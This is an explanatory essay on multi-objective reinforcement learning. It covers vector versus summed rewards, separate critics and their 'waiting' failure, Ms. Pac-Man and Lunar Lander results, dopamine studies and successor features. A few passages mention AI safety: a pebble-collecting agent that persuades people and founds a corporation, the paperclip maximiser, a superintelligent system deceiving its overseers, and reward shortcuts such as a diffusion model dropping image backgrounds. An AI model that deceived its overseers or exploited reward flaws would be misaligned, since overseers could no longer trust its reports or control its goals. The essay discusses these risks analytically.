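A defender of the single reward number can instead lengthen the episode. If the designer scores a whole year by the smaller of the two buildings' totals, the robot can alternate between the buildings, and a single utility for each year expresses the goal. This would not work for a hospital with one kidney and two patients, because there are no more kidneys to even things out. Someone who is indifferent between the patients but prefers a fair lottery to giving the kidney directly to either one violates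 the Independence axiom. A strict defender would call that preference irrational, though many people would consider it fair.

Bowling and colleagues show that limits on averages also conflict with Independence. Suppose the robot may scrape a wall at most once a day on average. A careful policy delivers 6 lunches a day with 1 scrape, and a fast one delivers 10 with 2. The careful policy is preferable because the fast one breaks the limit. Now suppose the robot stays in its garage on half of all days, chosen at random. The careful policy then averages 3 lunches a day, and the fast one averages 5 with 1 scrape. The fast policy is now preferable because it delivers more lunches and stays within the limit.

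Strict priorities violate Continuity. Suppose a designer insists that any reduction in the chance of an accident, however small, comes before any number of lunches. If the reward makes one accident as bad as losing 1,000 lunches, a policy that raises the risk by one in 10,000 loses only 0.1 lunches, so the robot will accept that risk to deliver one more lunch. A larger penalty reduces the acceptable risk but doesn't eliminate it. Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s that without Continuity, utility becomes a vector whose entries count in strict order. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on this result and identifies a simple condition under which preferences need a reward with two entries. It also shows that the best policies keep many convenient properties of the single-reward case, unlike policies under a constraint on an average.

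This is the strongest mathematical case for a vector reward, but it applies only to people who hold strict priorities. A defender of a single reward can point out that people cross busy roads to buy lunch, which suggests that they don't put safety strictly first. An engineer might still want a strict priority as a safeguard if no one can be trusted to set the penalty high enough.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove more broadly, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, that one Markov reward can put *all* policies in the same order as a rule that combines several expected returns only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. A policy's expected return is calculated by multiplying the reward for each action in each state by the number of times the policy takes that action there, with later times discounted, and adding up the results. A return calculated this way can rank policies in the same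 order as a rule based on several other returns only if it is a weighted sum of them. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes maximising the smallest return, giving some returns strict priority over others, maximising one return while another stays above a threshold, and counting how many returns reach their thresholds.

How a reward ranks imperfect policies matters because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment. A defender of single-number rewards can object that a designer usually wants the best policy and doesn't care how the others rank. Skalse and Abate agree that any single policy is easy to make optimal, as long as it takes a fixed action in each state. The designer can give 0 for that action and −1 for any other. But the designer has to know the policy already to write this reward.

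Skalse and Abate also cast doubt on Silver and colleagues' claim that a single reward can represent caution. A cautious designer might prefer 5 guaranteed lunches to an even chance of 11 or none, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually model this preference with a utility that rises ever more slowly as the total grows. With a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can make the return match such a utility across all possible runs. Adding the running total to the state solves this problem too, so Silver and colleagues are right only if the agent can keep track of that total.

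Some instructions seem impossible to express even with a vector reward. "Always be able to get back to the start" requires that the robot could return, whether or not it ever does, but a reward scores only what the robot does. A designer who knows the building can list the places the robot can return from, but Skalse and Abate show that no single reward works in every building. Adding a second entry of the same kind probably wouldn't help, because it would also score only what happens.

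### What a sum makes easier

Summing rewards also makes learning simpler. The temporal-difference rule can improve a decision at one junction without considering the rest of the maze, because earlier rewards don't affect which future is best. This doesn't work with a rule about averages, as Ding and colleagues show with a simulated spaceship that flies to another planet and back. A slow route always succeeds, a fast one succeeds 90 per cent of the time on each leg, and teleporting is instant but succeeds only 85 per cent of the time. The aim is to find the quickest policy that completes at least 88 per cent of round trips.

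The best policy, flying out by the fast route and returning by the slow one, succeeds on 90 per cent of trips and takes 14.5 units of time on average. But an agent that has reached the other planet and considers only the flight home will find the fast route's 90 per cent success rate good enough. Taking the fast route both ways succeeds on only 81 per cent of trips (0.9 × 0.9). The right choice of return route depends on the trips that failed before reaching the second planet, and an ordinary value estimate for that planet doesn't account for them.

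Ding and colleagues tried redesigning the reward, giving the learner statistics from across its training, and having it commit to several actions at once, but each approach had limitations. Small errors in the value estimates also caused problems, because a drift from 87 to 89 per cent can make a bad policy look acceptable. For these reasons, an engineer might reasonably choose a weighted sum that only approximates the real goal.

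### Learning from the parts of a sum

Even if a weighted sum is exactly right, it is useful for the agent to keep the parts in case the weights change. Suppose the lunch robot has tried A and B with a weight of 1 on each building, and has recorded only a total of 10 for each. If the south building becomes twice as important, the robot can't tell which policy is better. If it had kept the vectors, it could work out at once that A is still worth 10 and B is now worth 20. This argument about changing goals is one of the best that Vamplew and colleagues make.

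Friedman and Fontaine (2018), in *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to push a particle along a line towards a target, with one penalty for time and another for fuel. The agent received the penalty weights as input. After each step, the algorithm also calculated what the reward would have been under several other weights and stored those results for training. A user could then change the weights after training, and the agent would move faster or save fuel without further learning. The policies were close to the best possible, but not identical. For example, the agent saved fuel by accelerating gently when it should have accelerated hard and then coasted. The method also handled only rewards that were weighted sums.

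The defender can claim this result too, because the agent observed the current weights and every update used a single number. *Reward is enough* does not rule out an agent that observes its priorities, or the separate scores, alongside its reward. But the algorithm could calculate the extra rewards only because it had the time and fuel penalties separately. The experiment is therefore good evidence for keeping the parts separate during learning, but not evidence that the final goal has to be anything other than a sum.

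### The argument from animals

Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution selects only for reproductive fitness, but point out that the animals it produces have many drives, such as hunger, thirst and social bonding. Even an appetite for salt involves taste, signals from the digestive system and detectors of salt in the blood. Dopamine is a poor candidate for a single overall reward signal, because a fully expected reward doesn't trigger its release. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, may put different goods on a common scale, but their relative values change, with food counting for more when the animal is hungry.

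A single reward can still accommodate a changing exchange rate. If hunger is part of the animal's state, one reward function can assign 5 to a meal when the animal is hungry and 1 when it is full. The variety of dopamine signals doesn't rule out a single objective either, because a brain can use many teaching signals to pursue one objective. A defender of *Reward is enough* can also cite the evolutionary account, in which selection by a single standard produced all those drives, as support. Vamplew and colleagues reply that an engineer who knows which objectives matter should build them in rather than wait for a system to develop them.

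Their better argument is that one signal cannot combine pain, which needs a response now, with hunger, which can wait for hours. Urgency alone doesn't show this, since a reward can penalise a second of pain more than a second of hunger. But if the animal discounts the two at different rates, a single reward may be unable to express the sum. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Silviu Pitis and colleagues that adding rewards with different discount factors can make the best action depend on how much time has passed, which cannot happen with a Markov reward. Dopamine neurons do discount at different rates, though the known examples concern the same reward, not pain and hunger.

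### The argument from safety

To show how a simple reward could produce general intelligence, Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. It might learn to navigate, use tools, persuade people to help it and eventually found a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that enslaves humanity and uses up every resource to make paperclips. They argue that designers will find it easier to list several concerns than to combine them into one number.

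Adding more reward scores protects only what those scores measure. An agent with separate scores for pebbles and energy use would give people no more weight than the original pebble collector did. If the designers remember to include a score for people, they could add it to a single reward instead. A vector of separate scores is safer only if the rule for combining them is better than a sum, or if people can use the separate scores to oversee the system.

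Vamplew and colleagues propose a system for human oversight that would prepare policies for many possible trade-offs. People would choose one, review the results and switch to another if necessary, often without retraining. The system could also explain which objective it had sacrificed and what a different trade-off would have produced. In a situation unlike any in its training, such as a parrot loose in a factory, it could detect that it hadn't learned how to weigh the animal against production, and either ask someone or shut down.

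A defender of a single reward could reply that engineers can record the separate scores while training the system on their sum. That would preserve some of the explanations, but not the ready-made alternative policies. Vamplew and colleagues argue for these benefits but did not test them. They also concede that a superintelligent machine might deceive its overseers, in which case its own account of its trade-offs would be of little use.

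## Separate critics for separate rewards

A critic trained only on total reward might estimate that turning left in a maze is worth 3.6, without showing that this is 8.1 for food minus 4.5 for an electric shock on the way. In *reward decomposition*, each component of the reward has its own critic, and the agent chooses actions by the combined estimates. This can make learning faster and choices easier to explain. But if the critics learn in the most obvious way, their estimates can add up to more reward than the agent could ever collect.

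### When the parts add up

Critics that help choose actions usually estimate an *action value*, Q(s, a). This is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. Suppose an engineer splits the reward into n components:

R = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ

For any one policy, the action values then split in the same way:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

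This holds because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. In the maze, suppose turning left and then following the agent's usual route leads to a shock worth −5 on the second step and food worth 10 on the third. With γ = 0.9, the shock critic's value is −5 × 0.9 = −4.5 and the food critic's is 10 × 0.9² = 8.1. They add up to 3.6, the value a single critic would learn from the total reward.

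All the critics have to use the same discount factor, whereas dopamine neurons use different ones. The critics also have to evaluate the same policy, a condition engineers can easily break without noticing.

### An agent that waits for ever

Suppose an agent can go left for item A, go right for item B, or wait. Each item is worth 1, and either move ends the episode. One critic learns about A and the other about B, both by *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm that moves an action's value towards:

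r + γ × (value of the best action in the next state)

A single critic can safely use this rule because the agent will take the action the critic rates highest. With two critics, the best action is left for A and right for B, and the agent can't do both. Yet each critic calculates the value of waiting as if the agent would take its own best action next, which gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

| Action | Critic for A | Critic for B | Sum |
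|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The agent waits. On the next step nothing has changed, so it waits again, and it never collects either item.

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) calls such a state an *attractor*. The paper compares it to Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it can't choose between food and drink, but points out that the cause is different. The donkey is stuck because its options are equally good, so choosing at random would save it. The agent would be stuck even if A were worth 1.2, since waiting would then score 0.9 × 2.2 = 1.98. In this example, waiting scores highest whenever γ is larger than the better item's share of the total value, which is 0.5 for equal items.

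An agent can get stuck even if it has no action for waiting. Laroche and colleagues describe an agent with a fruit two steps away on each of three sides and a wall on the fourth. A step towards any fruit takes the agent further from the other two. With γ = 0.9, the critics' values for that step add up to 0.9 + 2 × 0.9³ = 2.36, while their values for walking into the wall, which leaves it in place, add up to 3 × 0.9² = 2.43. The agent therefore walks into the wall indefinitely, although it could eat all three fruits one after another.

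### Valuing the policy the agent follows

The remedy is for every critic to base its estimates on the action the agent will actually take next. Russell and Zimdars (2003) showed in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that this works if each critic learns by *Sarsa*, a rule that uses that action in place of "the best action" in the formula above. They also found that local Q-learning leads to worse overall behaviour.

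If the waiting agent switches to Sarsa, each critic updates using the agent's actual next action, which is to wait again, so its value for waiting moves from 0.9 towards 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If each update moves the value all the way to its target, the value falls to 0.48 after six updates. Waiting then has a total value of 0.96, less than the 1 for going left, so the agent moves. Once the agent reliably goes left, the critic for A assigns waiting a value of 0.9 and the critic for B assigns it 0, because the agent will never get B. The sum of 0.9 is correct, since waiting only delays item A by a step.

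Sarsa also has a drawback. A learning agent usually takes some random actions to explore, and Sarsa's values reflect the reward lost to those actions even if the agent stops exploring after training. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues adapted a rule that avoids this. The rule finds the action with the highest combined value in the next state, and every critic then uses its own value for that action. They proved that, with a table of values and enough experience, both the total and each component converge to the correct values for the best policy. Laroche and colleagues proposed the same correction and proved that it gives the best overall policy, provided every critic observes the full state.

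That condition conflicts with much of the appeal of separate critics, which is that each needs information about only a small part of the world. A critic for one fruit needs the agent's location and whether that fruit is still there. But the agent's next move also depends on the other fruits, so the critic can only estimate it, and the proof no longer applies.

Laroche and colleagues tested how much this matters in Pac-Boy, a small maze game with up to 75 fruits worth 1 point each and two ghosts, with a 10-point penalty for touching a ghost. Each fruit had a critic that observed only the agent's position and that fruit. With Q-learning and γ = 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost approached. With the corrected rule, it played almost perfectly, despite the missing guarantee.

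Q-learning also did well after the team lowered γ to 0.4, which is too low to produce the waiting illusion in the examples above. But at that γ, an agent gives distant rewards almost no value. A fruit ten steps away is worth 0.4⁹, or about 0.0003. When the team added random noise to the rewards, the noise obscured these small values. The corrected rule did better even with 100 times the noise variance.

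### Faster learning in Ms. Pac-Man

Engineers have sometimes accepted a slightly wrong total because the parts are much easier to learn. In another test by Laroche and colleagues, an agent collected five fruits on a small grid. The true value of a position depends on the best order for visiting the fruits. A simpler target adds up the values of the fruits as if each were the only one. A perfect estimate of the true value would have led to much better play, but with only 1,000 examples, neural networks played better when they learned the simpler target. They learned even faster with a separate output for each fruit.

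The best-known system of this kind is the Hybrid Reward Architecture, which van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues applied to the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding four ghosts. The screen holds more than 150 objects, so the game has around 10⁷⁷ possible states.

The system learned close to 1,800 estimates, one for each place it discovered in the game's four mazes. Each predicted how readily Ms. Pac-Man would reach that place if she moved at random, which involves only about a thousand states. To value a move, the system multiplied the estimate for each object's current position by the object's value, such as 10 for a pellet, and added up the results. Because every estimate was for the same random policy, the sum was consistent and the waiting illusion didn't arise. In the example with items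 A and B, each critic values waiting at 0.43 under random moves, so the total is only 0.86.

But the agent doesn't move at random, so valuing moves as if it did exaggerates danger. Laroche and colleagues give the example of a bridge, which an agent that values moves this way would avoid because a random walker might fall off.

Van Seijen's team trained the system on about 150 million frames. From the normal start, it scored 25,304 points, compared with 15,693 for human players and 6,673 for the best earlier learning systems. From starting points taken from human games, it scored 23,770, compared with 15,375 for human players and 2,251 for the best earlier learning systems.

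The team built much of this system by hand. Their program picked out Ms. Pac-Man, the ghosts, the fruit and the pellets from the screen. This preprocessing alone can't explain the scores, because a standard learner given the same input scored only 2,423 from the normal start. The team also added two components to make the agent explore, and a penalty of 1,000 for touching a ghost, which isn't part of the game's score.

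When only a few pellets were left, the ghost penalty outweighed them, so the agent stayed away from the ghosts and struggled to finish levels. The team fixed this by rescaling the total for all point-scoring objects to between 0 and 1 and reducing the ghost multiplier to 10. The engineers therefore set the trade-off between points and safety, and it changed with what was left in the maze.

A further version reached 999,990 points, the highest score the game can display. It recorded every sequence of moves that completed a level without losing a life, then replayed it when the level came up again. Replay worked because, from the normal start, the same moves always produce the same result. Van Seijen and colleagues describe this as a weakness of testing from that start. Because the score relied on replay, it is little evidence about separate critics.

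The team's simpler fruit-collecting game provides better evidence. They trained the same network with either one value estimate or ten, and the version with ten learned clearly better. But separate estimates are not essential for playing Ms. Pac-Man well. DeepMind's MuZero later scored far higher by learning from the undivided game score, though with much more training.

### Explaining choices by their parts

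Separate critics can also show why an agent chose one action over another. For each reward component, an engineer subtracts the value of the rejected action from the value of the chosen one. Juozapaitis and colleagues display these differences as bars and, if there are too many to read easily, pick out the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Suppose firing a spacecraft's engine scores 6 higher than doing nothing on speed, 3 higher on position and 1 higher on balance, but 4 lower on fuel. The speed advantage alone outweighs the fuel disadvantage, so the explanation can be shortened to say that the craft fires its engine to slow down.

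The team used these explanations on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down gently. Besides rewards for landing and penalties for crashing, the task includes shaping rewards for actions such as approaching the pad and slowing down. Agents trained with Sarsa or the corrected rule landed safely and consistently, but their success hid a problem. The bars showed that the shaping rewards determined almost all their choices, even near the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most.

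The bars also exposed a bug. In agents trained with local Q-learning, some components that could only give penalties had large *positive* values. The team traced this to the optimiser, the program that adjusts the network. It produced small positive errors early in training, and later updates amplified them. The errors would have been much harder to spot in a single total.

Explanations of this kind are only as reliable as the critics behind them. In another of the team's tests, an agent trained by the Q-learning version of the Hybrid Reward Architecture stood directly below a treasure worth 15 and kept walking into a wall. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode. The treasure critic gave a step into the wall nearly as high a value as taking the treasure, because the treasure would still be there afterwards. The gold critic added to the wall step the value of gold elsewhere, which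 the agent would never fetch. This is the waiting illusion again. The engineers could see its source in the explanation's bars, but someone who took the bars at face value would have concluded that the agent was on its way to get the gold.

*Explaining reinforcement learning to mere mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward bars on non-experts, alongside maps of which parts of the screen influenced the agent. The bars helped people understand the agent's behaviour.

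### Several bodily needs

Hunger and thirst are natural candidates for separate critics. In 2023 Zack Dulberg and colleagues tested this idea with simulations in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*. Their agents had to keep several bodily variables, such as energy level, close to healthy values. A *modular* agent had a subagent for each need, while a *monolithic* agent learned from one measure of how well it was meeting all of them. The 2025 review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* describes the subagents as learning independently and competing only when the agent selects an action.

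The modular agents were much better at keeping their variables in balance, in both stable and changing environments, and their advantage held as the number of needs grew. They also explored without relying on random moves added by the programmers. Competition between needs can lead to exploration because a trip to find food takes the water subagent to places it would not have chosen, where it may learn about a new source of water.

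Separate learning also helps when the world changes. If a pond dries up, the water subagent has to revise its estimates, but the food subagent's estimates still hold. A monolithic agent has to revise a total that mixes the two. This advantage depends on each subagent valuing its own best course of action, which also causes the waiting illusion. If the critics instead value the agent's actual policy, they all have to relearn, because the dry pond changes where the agent goes and therefore how much food it will find. Bodily needs probably make the illusion less dangerous, because an agent that waits gets hungrier, and waiting soon stops looking like the best option.

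The experiment supports the idea that animals benefit from separate learning systems for separate needs, and tail dopamine's role in avoiding threats suggests that brains have something similar. But the programmers defined each need and measured it accurately. If an agent's thirst sensor had been wrong, its water subagent would have become very good at satisfying the wrong measurement.

### One actor, several critics

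In an actor–critic system with several critics, each critic produces its own temporal-difference error, and the actor, which chooses the actions, learns from some combination of these errors. *Relationship Explainable Multi-objective Optimization Via Vector Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan and Cao, 2019) describes an early version for simulated robots, with one actor and a critic for each objective. The system also learned a table of weights for how much each objective affected the others.

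Adding the critics' errors gives the ordinary temporal-difference error for the total reward, so perfectly accurate critics would give the actor the same signal as a single one. Separate critics can therefore help the actor only if their estimates are more accurate than a single critic's or the engineer rescales their errors before adding them. The same arithmetic applies to language models trained without a critic, where subtracting the group's average from each reward and adding the results is the same as subtracting the average total from the total.

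Rescaling is often necessary. If one reward varies by 100 points and another by 0.1, the second will hardly affect training. Dividing each error by its usual size gives them equal influence, but it also changes what the system learns to maximise. A reward the designer meant to be minor can end up counting as much as the main one.

*Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values* (Tajmajer, 2017) gives an example of how rescaling can fail when the estimates are used directly to choose actions. A robot vacuum cleaner approaches a wall, and two networks each rate its options from 0 to 1. For left, straight on and right, the collision network gives 0, 0.6 and 1, while the cleaning network gives 1, 0.5 and 0. The totals are 1, 1.1 and 1, so the robot drives into the wall. The ratings don't reflect that a collision matters more at that moment than a patch of dirt. Tajmajer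 therefore has each network also estimate how much reward or penalty is nearby, and weights its ratings accordingly. With a weight of 0.9 for collisions and 0.2 for cleaning, the totals become 0.2, 0.64 and 0.9, and the robot turns right.

A recent system for generating images uses separate critics for much the same reason. The system is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, but the reward arrives only for the finished picture. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) turned a copy of the generator into a critic that estimates the final reward from an unfinished picture. The critic has a separate output, or *value head*, for each reward. They report that a single head for all the rewards learned slowly because the rewards differed in scale and depended on different aspects of the image. Some curiosity-driven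 systems also use two value heads, one for the task reward and one for the novelty reward.

Liang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three equally weighted rewards and compared the results with those from GRPO, which has no critic and instead compares pictures within a group.

| Reward | Before training | GRPO | Separate value heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct objects and arrangement (GenEval) | 0.201 | 0.771 | 0.924 |
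| Predicted human preference (HPSv2.1) | 0.175 | 0.339 | 0.313 |
| Match between text and image (CLIP) | 0.228 | 0.280 | 0.277 |

The system with value heads did much better than GRPO on the first reward and slightly worse on the other two. GRPO has no critic, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from having *separate* heads. When Liang and colleagues trained on GenEval alone, the score reached 0.976, but the pictures often lost their backgrounds. Adding the human-preference reward delayed this kind of shortcut but didn't eliminate it. The delay came from the second reward rather than the separate heads, since training with a single critic on the summed rewards would also have favored keeping the backgrounds.

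### A wrong component stays wrong

The proofs that the corrected rule works show that an agent with accurate critics ends up with the best policy for the total reward, as it would with a single accurate critic. If that policy exploits a mistake in the reward, separating the critics won't prevent it. In the digit task, where the verifier checks only the last pair, a critic for correctness would learn to predict full marks for an answer that gets that pair right, even if all the other digits are wrong. Adding a second critic, such as one for brevity, wouldn't change that prediction.

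Separate critics could still help someone find the mistake. The Lunar Lander charts were useful because the engineers knew that avoiding a crash should matter near the ground and could see that it hardly did. In the digit task, however, a chart would show a tall bar labelled "correctness" for the wrong answer, and an engineer would have to check the answer to discover that the label was false.

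## Separate value estimates that can be reweighted

If the weights on several rewards never change, accurate separate critics lead to the same choices as one accurate critic of the total. Separate estimates are much more useful when the weights change, as they do when an animal runs short of something it needs.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats with three metal levers that slid out of the cage walls. After the first lever appeared, a tube in the rat's mouth delivered water about three times as salty as the sea. After the second, it delivered sugar water, and after the third, nothing. The rats did not have to press any of the levers. They learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite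 wall.

After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of a severe sodium shortage, a state the rats had never been in. The next day, they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They liked the sugar lever as much as before and still ignored the third lever. When the researchers later delivered the salt water again, the rats licked their paws and stuck out their tongues, as they do for sugar, but tasting it did not make the lever any more attractive. Once the rats' sodium levels returned to normal, the salt lever repelled them again, though less strongly than before the injections.

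A temporal-difference learner can't do this. Suppose it has learned a value of −1 for the salt lever. That value changes only when a prediction error occurs, and none has occurred since the last training session, so the value is still −1 when the lever reappears. If the salt water now counts as +1, the first taste gives an error of 1 − (−1) = 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value rises to −0.8, and it takes seven tastes in total to rise above zero.

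It wouldn't help to add the need for salt to the learner's state so that "salt lever while short of salt" has its own value. Like the rats, the learner has never been in that state, so it has no experience from which to estimate that value.

Robinson and Berridge explain the result with a model from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, which adds a term for the animal's bodily state to the learned value. The term is zero in the state the animal trained in. In a salt-deprived rat, it is large enough to turn a negative value positive. But the term can't be the same for every cue, or the third lever would have become attractive too. The rats must have remembered that the first lever predicted *saltiness*, as well as how unpleasant it was.

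### Reward Bases

The Reward Bases model, in which Millidge and colleagues score food and water separately, provides this kind of memory. If m is the animal's current need for each type of reward, the total reward in state x is:

r(x) = m₁r₁(x) + m₂r₂(x) + …

Each type has its own value estimate, which the model corrects by the usual temporal-difference rule, using that type's own prediction error:

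δᵢ = rᵢ(x) + γVᵢ(next state) − Vᵢ(x)

The needs come in again when the animal evaluates its situation:

V(x) = m₁V₁(x) + m₂V₂(x) + …

A change in need therefore changes the total value immediately, without new learning. In their simulation of the salt experiment, Millidge and colleagues gave salt a weight of −1 during training and 0.5 during the shortage. The table adds the third lever, which they did not simulate.

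| Lever | Salt predicted | Sugar predicted | Value with normal sodium | Value when short of sodium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Sugar | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third lever's value stays at zero whatever the weights are, which is consistent with the rats' behaviour. The team chose the weight of 0.5 to match that behaviour, so the model can reproduce the reversal but doesn't predict its strength. The direction of the reversal is easier to explain. If the weight is the body's target salt level minus its current level, it is negative for an animal with too much salt and positive for one with too little. A circuit that calculates this difference could work the first time an animal runs short of salt.

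The model must also assume that the rat keeps track of salt even when salt is unpleasant. Animals don't always do this. Millidge and colleagues cite an experiment in which animals were trained, while full, with a cue that predicted food. In later tests, their dopamine neurons responded to the food but not to the cue, as if the animals had learned nothing. To account for this, a second version of the model multiplies each prediction error by the current need, which makes the learning rate proportional to the need squared. An animal with half the usual hunger then learns about food a quarter as fast, and one with no hunger learns nothing about it. An engineer who wants reweightable values would probably not copy this feature.

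The salt result might instead reflect *model-based* planning, in which the rat looks ahead from the lever to the taste and judges how good that taste would be now. Robinson and Berridge favour a version in which the rat remembers the sensation but not its past value. Millidge and colleagues reply that simpler learning is enough to explain the result, and that fruit flies, which have no cortex, also adjust their behaviour to their needs. An experiment in which the lever leads directly to salt can't distinguish the two accounts.

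The ability also doesn't seem to extend to everything a rat does. In some earlier experiments, salt-deprived rats did not work for salt until they had tasted it while deprived. If the brain kept separate values for actions as well as for cues, those rats should have started working immediately.

### Do dopamine neurons specialise by need?

Reward Bases requires several prediction errors, so dopamine neurons should differ in which types of reward they respond to most. Millidge and colleagues looked for this difference in recordings from an earlier study of a monkey that saw pictures predicting three amounts of juice and two amounts of banana. The monkey's choices had already shown how much it valued each of these rewards.

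In 7 of the 19 neurons, the response to value depended on whether the reward was juice or banana. None of 1,000 random shuffles of the reward types produced as many as seven such neurons. One neuron's firing dropped below its resting rate when the monkey saw the picture for the larger piece of banana, even though this was the monkey's second-favourite reward. Across all the neurons, responses to the best juice and the best banana were essentially uncorrelated, whereas a single reward prediction error should make them rise together. Most neurons mixed signals for the two reward types, but in simulations the model still learned correct values from such mixed signals.

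The team describes this support as preliminary, since it comes from 19 neurons in one animal. Results from larger samples in mice are more complicated. Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, recorded from dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area while thirsty mice drank. About ten minutes after the mice began drinking, when the water bottle was gone, 39 per cent of the neurons became more active as the water reached the blood. When the team infused water or liquid food directly into the stomach, a neuron's response to one did not predict its response to the other. These signals also contribute to learning, since mice learned to prefer a drink that rehydrated them, but not if the researchers silenced the dopamine neurons after each drink.

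Responses to *cues* look much less specialised. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) trained mice to visit one port for food after one tone and another for water after a second tone. In hungry mice, 72 per cent of 84 dopamine neurons responded to both tones, as did 62 per cent of 69 neurons in thirsty mice. Neurons that responded more strongly to one tone also tended to respond more strongly to the other.

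Need strongly affected the size of these responses. The average peak was about three times as high for the food tone as for the water tone in hungry mice, and the reverse was true in thirsty mice. The team also switched on the hunger-promoting AgRP neurons in mice that had eaten and drunk freely. The average response to the food tone rose from 2.4 to 6.1 units, while the response to the water tone did not change significantly.

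Bodily needs therefore do weight dopamine responses separately, as the model requires. But if most neurons respond to both tones, the brain may apply the weights before the signals reach the dopamine neurons. Mamaligas and colleagues argue that it does, because making a dopamine neuron more excitable overall would strengthen its responses to both tones. The results count against the simplest form of Reward Bases, in which each dopamine neuron serves one need, but are compatible with the version with mixtures. They are also consistent with an ordinary reward prediction error whose inputs already reflect hunger and thirst. In that case, the separate value estimates would have to be elsewhere.

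A bodily need can even reverse the dopamine response to a taste. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the taste of salt normally pushed the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below its resting level, but in sodium-depleted rats it produced larger peaks than sugar had. Hunger may also weaken dopamine responses to other rewards. Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, report that AgRP neurons amplify dopamine responses to food and suppress responses to non-food rewards. Mamaligas and colleagues, however, saw no such suppression for water cues.

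### Successor features

Reward Bases is a compact form of an older idea. Four years before he and Schultz published their account of dopamine, Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the *successor representation*. For each state, the learner stores how often it expects to visit every other state from then on, with later visits counting for less. If M(s, s′) is the expected number of discounted visits to s′ after starting in s, then:

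V(s) = the sum over all states s′ of M(s, s′) × R(s′)

The learner can update M by temporal-difference learning, using visits to states in place of rewards. If food moves from one corner of a maze to another, the learner only has to change R and recompute the sum.

The successor representation works for any reward that depends on the state, but it takes a lot of memory. In a test by Millidge and colleagues with 36 squares and three types of object, it stored 36 × 36 = 1,296 numbers. Reward Bases stored 36 × 3 = 108 and performed about as well.

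Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, generalised the idea from visits to features. Let φ (phi) be a list of features of what just happened, such as how much food and water the agent received, and let w be a list of weights. The reward is each feature times its weight, added up, which mathematicians write as φ·w. The *successor features* ψ (psi) are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent expects after taking action a in state s and then following policy π:

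ψ(s, a) = the average of φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w

Here φ₁ is what the agent meets on the next step, φ₂ on the step after that, and so on. The equation separates what the agent expects to happen, ψ, from how much it matters, w. As examples, Barreto and colleagues suggest hunger and thirst, and a factory whose production line stays the same while the prices of its goods change.

The agent can also work out the weights from examples. If one unit of food gave a reward of 4 and one unit of water gave a reward of −2, the weights are 4 and −2. With many features and noisy rewards, the agent can estimate the weights with linear regression, a standard statistical method, which is usually much easier than learning a task from scratch.

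### Two doors

A successor feature ψ predicts what will happen if the agent follows a particular policy π, but when the agent's needs change, it should often follow a different policy.

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door opens into a room where it can take either one unit of food or one unit of water, but not both. Written as (food, water), those options are worth (1, 0) and (0, 1). The right door leads to 0.6 units of food, worth (0.6, 0). There is no discounting.

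While the agent was learning, it chose at random in the left room, so its estimates are (0.5, 0.5) for the left door and (0.6, 0) for the right. It then becomes hungry but not thirsty, which makes its weights (1, 0). The left door now scores 0.5 and the right door 0.6, so the agent goes right, even though it could have taken the full unit of food in the left room. It makes this mistake despite having the correct weights and estimates that were accurate for its earlier behavior.

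Learning while hungry doesn't solve the problem. An agent that always takes the food in the left room will learn (1, 0) for that door. When it later becomes thirsty, both doors score zero for water, and it has no reason to choose the one with water behind it. Letting each critic assume its own best action would give the left door (1, 1). That works for an agent with only one need, but an agent with both needs would expect a meal and a drink when it can take only one. The same mistake made the agent with two critics wait for ever.

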